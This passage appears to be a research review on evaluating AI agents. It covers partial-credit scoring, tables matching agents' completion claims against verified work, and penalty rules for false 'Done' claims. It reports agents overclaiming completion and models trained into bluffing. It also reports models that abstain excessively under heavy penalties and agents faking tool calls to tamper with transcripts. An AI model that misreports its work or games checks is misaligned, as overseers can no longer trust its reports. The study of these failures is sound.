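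These low averages include some credit that an idle agent would also get, so the difference between the two UI-TARS models is more informative than either score alone.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of agents that gather information from the web and organize it, also treats the success rate as too coarse and adds three partial measures. The strictest counts only checkpoints in which every evaluation step is correct, another gives credit for part of a checkpoint, and the loosest is the share of all steps that are correct. An agent that gets four of five steps right in every checkpoint would score 0 on the strictest measure and 0.8 on the other two. Publishing all three would show readers that the agent got most steps right but completed no checkpoint.

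Partial credit does not always help rank agents. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compared three ways of scoring the same runs. In one comparison, pass-or-fail scoring could not separate three models, and adding credit for work that fell short of a reference solution left them tied. Only credit for doing better than the reference solution separated all three. But on a benchmark about making software faster, credit for work short of the reference helped most. That benchmark's official score separated the models worst because it uses the harmonic mean, a kind of average in which failed tasks dominate.

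The average can also rank agents differently from the pass rate, as it did in ClawForge. In *EverydayBench*, the two rankings were highly correlated across agents (0.902), but Qwen Code running GPT-6 Sol ranked seventeenth by average score and eighth by pass rate.

These are reasons to publish both numbers, as Snorkel AI does on its leaderboard and Kerboua and colleagues do for WebArena-Pro. In WebArena-Pro, a run counts as a success only if its partial score is 1, so adding partial credit never changes the success rate. Qin and colleagues report a separate all-or-nothing measure because a high partial score can hide one fatal violation. Publishing both numbers is enough to tell A from B, but to tell B from C, an evaluator also has to publish what the agents claimed.

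### A table of claims and verified progress

Also publishing the number of tasks that each agent declared complete would not be enough to show whether those claims are true. Suppose an agent declares 50 of 100 tasks complete and the verifier confirms 50. The agent's claims could be all true, if these are the same 50 tasks, or all false, if the two sets don't overlap.

*Relic* (2026), a study of groups of agents, avoids this problem by checking whether the evaluator confirmed each issue that the agents declared complete. The researchers had planted these issues for the agents to resolve. Depending on the setup, the evaluator did not confirm 43% to 52% of the issues declared complete.

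The same matching works for whole tasks. The evaluator sorts each run by what the agent reported (done, partial or failed) and by its verified progress (none, some or all of the work), then counts the runs in each combination.

An agent cut off by a time limit may leave no final report. In *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), agents had to install research software on blank machines, and they stopped by themselves in only 102 of 181 failed runs. The other 79 would need a separate row, so that nobody mistakes a missing report for an honest one. A report can also describe the work without saying whether it is complete, as in the "omission" category that Smyth and colleagues used. These reports also need their own row, because counting them as "partial" would credit an agent with a disclosure it never made.

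For the three invented agents, which always made a clear report, the table looks like this:

| Final report | No progress | Some progress | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | none | B: 50 | A: 40 |
| Partial | none | C: 50 | none |
| Failed | A: 60, B: 50, C: 50 | none | none |

False completion claims are the runs in the "Done" row that fall short of full completion. Runs in the last column reported as "partial" or "failed" would be the opposite error, in which an agent finishes the work but says it hasn't. An evaluator who uses a second pass mark can split the middle column at that mark to show how many false claims came from nearly finished work.

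## Whether scoring should reward honest partial reports

Almost every formula described so far gives two budget agents the same score if one writes "Done." and the other admits that the approval is missing. If a person or a model grades the message, the false claim may get a higher score, as confident endings did with the model judges in Advani's study. Yang and colleagues cite a similar case from training, in which a model that simulated the responses of an agent's tools learned to insert assurances of success into them. This raised its scores from a model judge without making the simulation more accurate.

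### The hypothesis that training rewards the appearance of completion

Smyth and colleagues suggest that overclaiming comes from the later stages of a model's training, which strengthen whatever behavior earns a good rating or reward. If graders can't reliably tell a finished task from one that only looks finished, this training rewards both. This hardly matters on easy tasks, because the agent does the work and reports it. On long or tedious tasks, doing the work takes much more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little.

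They describe two ways this could happen. Graders may prefer convincing summaries, so that a model gets a lower rating for admitting a gap than for claiming completion. Or the training tasks may be so easy that models always do what they report. There would then be no false claims for training to penalize, and the habit of reporting success would carry over to harder work.

Smyth and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. They note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its actions to its own graders, which had rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, yet their reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete file reviews. The training may still have had an effect, because the study did not compare these models with versions that lacked it, and the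 file reviews, unlike the training tasks, were all possible to finish.

There is better evidence that a reward of this kind can cause bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether a Python function was correct. The answer "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed. The answer "correct" was never checked, so a model could always earn a reward by calling a buggy function correct. When this bluff earned clearly more reward on average than an honest attempt, training eliminated nearly all the honest answers.

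In a parallel experiment with logic puzzles, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could still separate true cases from false ones after the model had stopped reporting the difference. The model still had the information but was no longer rewarded for reporting it. The experiments used one-word verdicts from models with about 3 billion parameters, so they don't show that the same thing happened to the large agents that Smyth and colleagues tested.

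### A rule with a break-even point

A separate score for the claim could change the incentive. Suppose a true completion claim earns B points, a false one costs C points, and an honest partial report earns 0. The score for the work stays as it was, so the budget agent keeps its 7 points whichever message it sends. If the agent has a chance q of having finished, then:

expected score of claiming completion = q × B − (1 − q) × C

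Claiming beats an honest partial report when this is above 0, which means:

q > C / (B + C)

With no penalty for false claims, claiming success raises an agent's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. With a reward of B = 1 for a true claim and a penalty of C = 3 for a false one, claiming raises the expected score only when that chance is above 75%. In the AppWorld runs that Advani studied, agents claimed success 2,014 times, and 589 of those claims were true. Those claims would total 589 points without the penalty and −3,686 with it, while never claiming success would score 0.

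| Penalty C (with B = 1) | Claiming pays above | Total score of the 2,014 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +589 |
| 1 | 50% | −836 |
| 3 | 75% | −3,686 |
| 9 | 90% | −12,236 |

The penalty also gives the agent a reason to check its work. Without a penalty, an agent that is 60% sure it has finished can expect 0.6 points from writing "Done.", and checking first adds nothing unless the agent repairs what it finds. With a penalty of 3, the unchecked claim has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. A reliable check would bring the expected score back to 0.6, because the agent could claim completion only when that is true.

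If the verifier wrongly fails 10% of correct work, the break-even point rises. An agent facing a penalty of 3 then has to be about 83% sure that its work is correct before claiming completion raises its expected score, because 0.75 / 0.9 ≈ 0.83. A careful agent would sometimes not claim completion even when it had probably finished the work.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits the rule to Chow, whose 1970 paper dealt with recognition systems that can decline to answer. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of C to B, so evaluators who disagree about point values can still agree on how sure an agent should be.

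### The comparison with grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about answering questions. It proves that if a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, "I don't know" is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer, because a guess can't lower the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know".

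They propose telling the model in the instructions to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, as in the example above (their text prints 2, which doesn't fit the formula). Some school examinations have long worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

The comparison with agents is imperfect because a model that says "I don't know" gives up any chance of credit, whereas an agent that admits a missing step keeps its credit for the work. Where evaluators ignore the agent's message, admitting the gap doesn't lower its score, so the argument about guessing does not explain a false "Done." The argument does apply where success requires the agent to declare that it has finished, as in some of AgentBoard's tasks. There, an unsure agent with nothing left to try loses nothing by issuing the action "finish".

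Scoring can also reward guessing during the work. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of a database task in which the agent lacks a record number. The evaluators compare only the table's final state with the correct one. An agent that guesses the number correctly gets the same score as one that verified it, while an agent that stops to ask uses up turns and may not finish.

Telling a model when to abstain may not make it follow that rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 12 versions of small open models short factual questions and told them to answer only above a stated confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, although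 it should have made the models more cautious.

Offering these models a phrase changed their behavior, but changing the stakes had almost no effect. Moon also describes a later test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

### Scoring the description of what is missing

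The rule so far gives every honest partial report the same 0, however useful it is. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) scores the report itself. The benchmark has 72 tasks in which a system must reach a conclusion from business documents, some of which it may not have permission to read. In one, the visible documents suggest that a company purchase can go ahead with caution, but a restricted document shows an uninsured liability that should stop it. One visible document states that it leaves out restricted material, so the system has a reason to qualify its answer.

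Each task has six invented documents and a known correct answer, both for someone who can read everything and for someone with the system's permissions. In 14 tasks, nothing important is missing, so a system that always complains of missing evidence will be wrong on those. Tallam reports four measures:

- whether the answer is right, given what the system could see;
- whether the system correctly judged that its evidence was complete or incomplete;
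- how well its report names the missing evidence, the restricted area it is in and the conclusions it affects;
- how often the system presents an incomplete answer as complete without a correct report of the gap.

Tallam first ran three scripted behaviors, with these results across the three kinds of task:

| Behavior | Answer score | Gap-report score | Incomplete tasks presented as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
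| Answers from the visible documents and mentions no gap | 0.58 to 0.67 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 100% |
| Gives the same answer with a warning | 0.58 to 0.67 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0% |
| Withholds the answer when policy requires it and reports the gap fully | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Like the two budget agents, the silent system and the one that adds a warning get identical answer scores, but they differ on the other measures.

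Tests on real models suggest that describing gaps is a separate skill from answering well. On the tasks about company purchases, GPT-4o gave worse answers than Claude Sonnet (0.469 against 0.586) but described the gaps better (0.650 against 0.533). Claude Haiku presented 28.6% of the incomplete tasks as complete. On the tasks about security incidents it never did this, but it withheld its answer in 21.4% of the cases where a partial answer would have been acceptable.

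Tallam calls these results preliminary, partly because the models ran through different setups. The gaps also come from access limits, not unfinished work, and a document that mentions restricted files is probably easier to notice than a forgotten step. Tallam did not train any model on the scores, so the study can't show whether crediting good gap reports would lead models to write more of them.

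An evaluator also has to decide how much credit silence should get. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should not act, and it counts an agent that does nothing and says nothing as a failure, because the user has nothing to act on. This happened in 17.8% of the relevant runs. Giving silence half credit barely changed the ranking of the 17 models, but full credit raised Kimi K2.5's main score by 24.1 percentage points. Omissions were also common in the file reviews, so scoring both silence and a disclosed gap as 0 would give agents no reason to disclose gaps.

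### Agents that hedge everything

Penalizing false claims of completion might teach agents never to claim they finished. Under the rule above, an agent that always writes "this may be incomplete" scores 0 and misses a point whenever it had finished. Missing those points is only a mild deterrent for an agent that is rarely 75% sure it finished.

Evaluators can discourage vagueness more strongly by applying the rule to each checkpoint. For example, a true claim that a checkpoint is done could earn 1 point, a false one could lose 3, and a checkpoint that the agent reports as unfinished or doesn't mention could earn 0.

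| Work done | Final message | Rule for the whole task | Rule for each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but the approval | "Done" | −3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| All but the approval | "Four of five steps done; approval still missing" | 0 | 4 |
| All but the approval | "I worked on the budget" | 0 | 0 |
| First colleague's figures only | "Done" | −3 | 1 − 12 = −11 |
| First colleague's figures only | "I only have the first colleague's figures" | 0 | 1 |

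The specific, honest message now scores best for either amount of work. A false "Done" also loses more points when more work is missing, as people who favor the graded view would want. But a bare "Done" without the approval still scores higher than the vague message, and an evaluator who finds that unacceptable needs a penalty above 4.

Rewarding admissions too heavily can backfire. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, "buggy" was the honest verdict on a faulty program. When attempting that verdict earned, on average, three times as much reward as bluffing, two code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. When it earned twice as much, they accepted correct programs about as often as they had before training.

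### Agents that stop early

An agent could also do the easy part of a task and try to earn credit by accurately reporting what it left undone. Under the rule for each checkpoint, this earns less than finishing, because an unfinished step never earns anything. Adding a bonus for the admission would change that. If an honest partial report earned A points, claiming completion would raise the agent's expected score only if its confidence that it had finished was above (A + C) / (B + C), and an agent that attempted nothing could still earn A by saying so.

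This danger has appeared in training experiments. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and c, a value between 0 and 1, for a safe alternative such as abstaining. Subtracting c from all three payoffs gives the rule above, with a break-even point of c. In a maze where a small network could head for the goal or an easily reached safe square, two standard training methods with c = 0.4 soon produced a network that always chose the safe square. Once it did so nearly every time, it had too few other attempts to learn from.

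Their own method changes the training objective so the pressure to succeed does not fade when success is rare. On competition mathematics, a model they trained this way gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time when told to be careful and 79.1% of the time when told always to answer. Its share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. In the game Minesweeper, a moderate reward for playing safe raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%.

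Bottman and Oblomkov penalized wrong answers on school mathematics problems, using a model that initially got 70% right. Their published ratios correspond to penalties of about 3 and 9. At about 3, the one model they trained kept answering, although its initial accuracy was slightly below the break-even point of 75%. At about 9, both training runs produced a model that nearly always said it didn't know. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

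These results suggest that a moderate penalty could work, but they concern whether to answer, not how to report a partly finished job. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks.

### Agents that fake the evidence

A more serious risk is that agents learn to satisfy the checks without doing the work, which is why Qin and colleagues do not recommend their checklist scores for training. A checklist gives an agent many small, precisely worded targets. The agent could earn points without meeting the requirements by fabricating tool outputs or writing text that matches an item's wording.

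Their scoring, which ignores the agent's own claims, has some protection against this. When they replaced the decisive evidence for an item with a plausible but wrong value, the judge changed its verdict from "yes" to "no" in 73.5% of cases. But this tests whether the judge notices wrong values, and an agent that fakes evidence would presumably use correct ones.

Smyth and colleagues cite a METR report on a 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Yang and colleagues see a similar risk in training agents with a detector of false claims, because the agents may learn to evade it instead of reporting accurately.

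The best defense is for a verifier to inspect the finished work in a place the agent can't alter. For the budget task, it could look for the director's approval in the director's messages rather than the agent's log. This works less well for claims about steps that leave no trace in the finished work. A spreadsheet looks the same whether or not the agent tested its formulas, so to check that claim, an evaluator still needs a log the agent can't write to.
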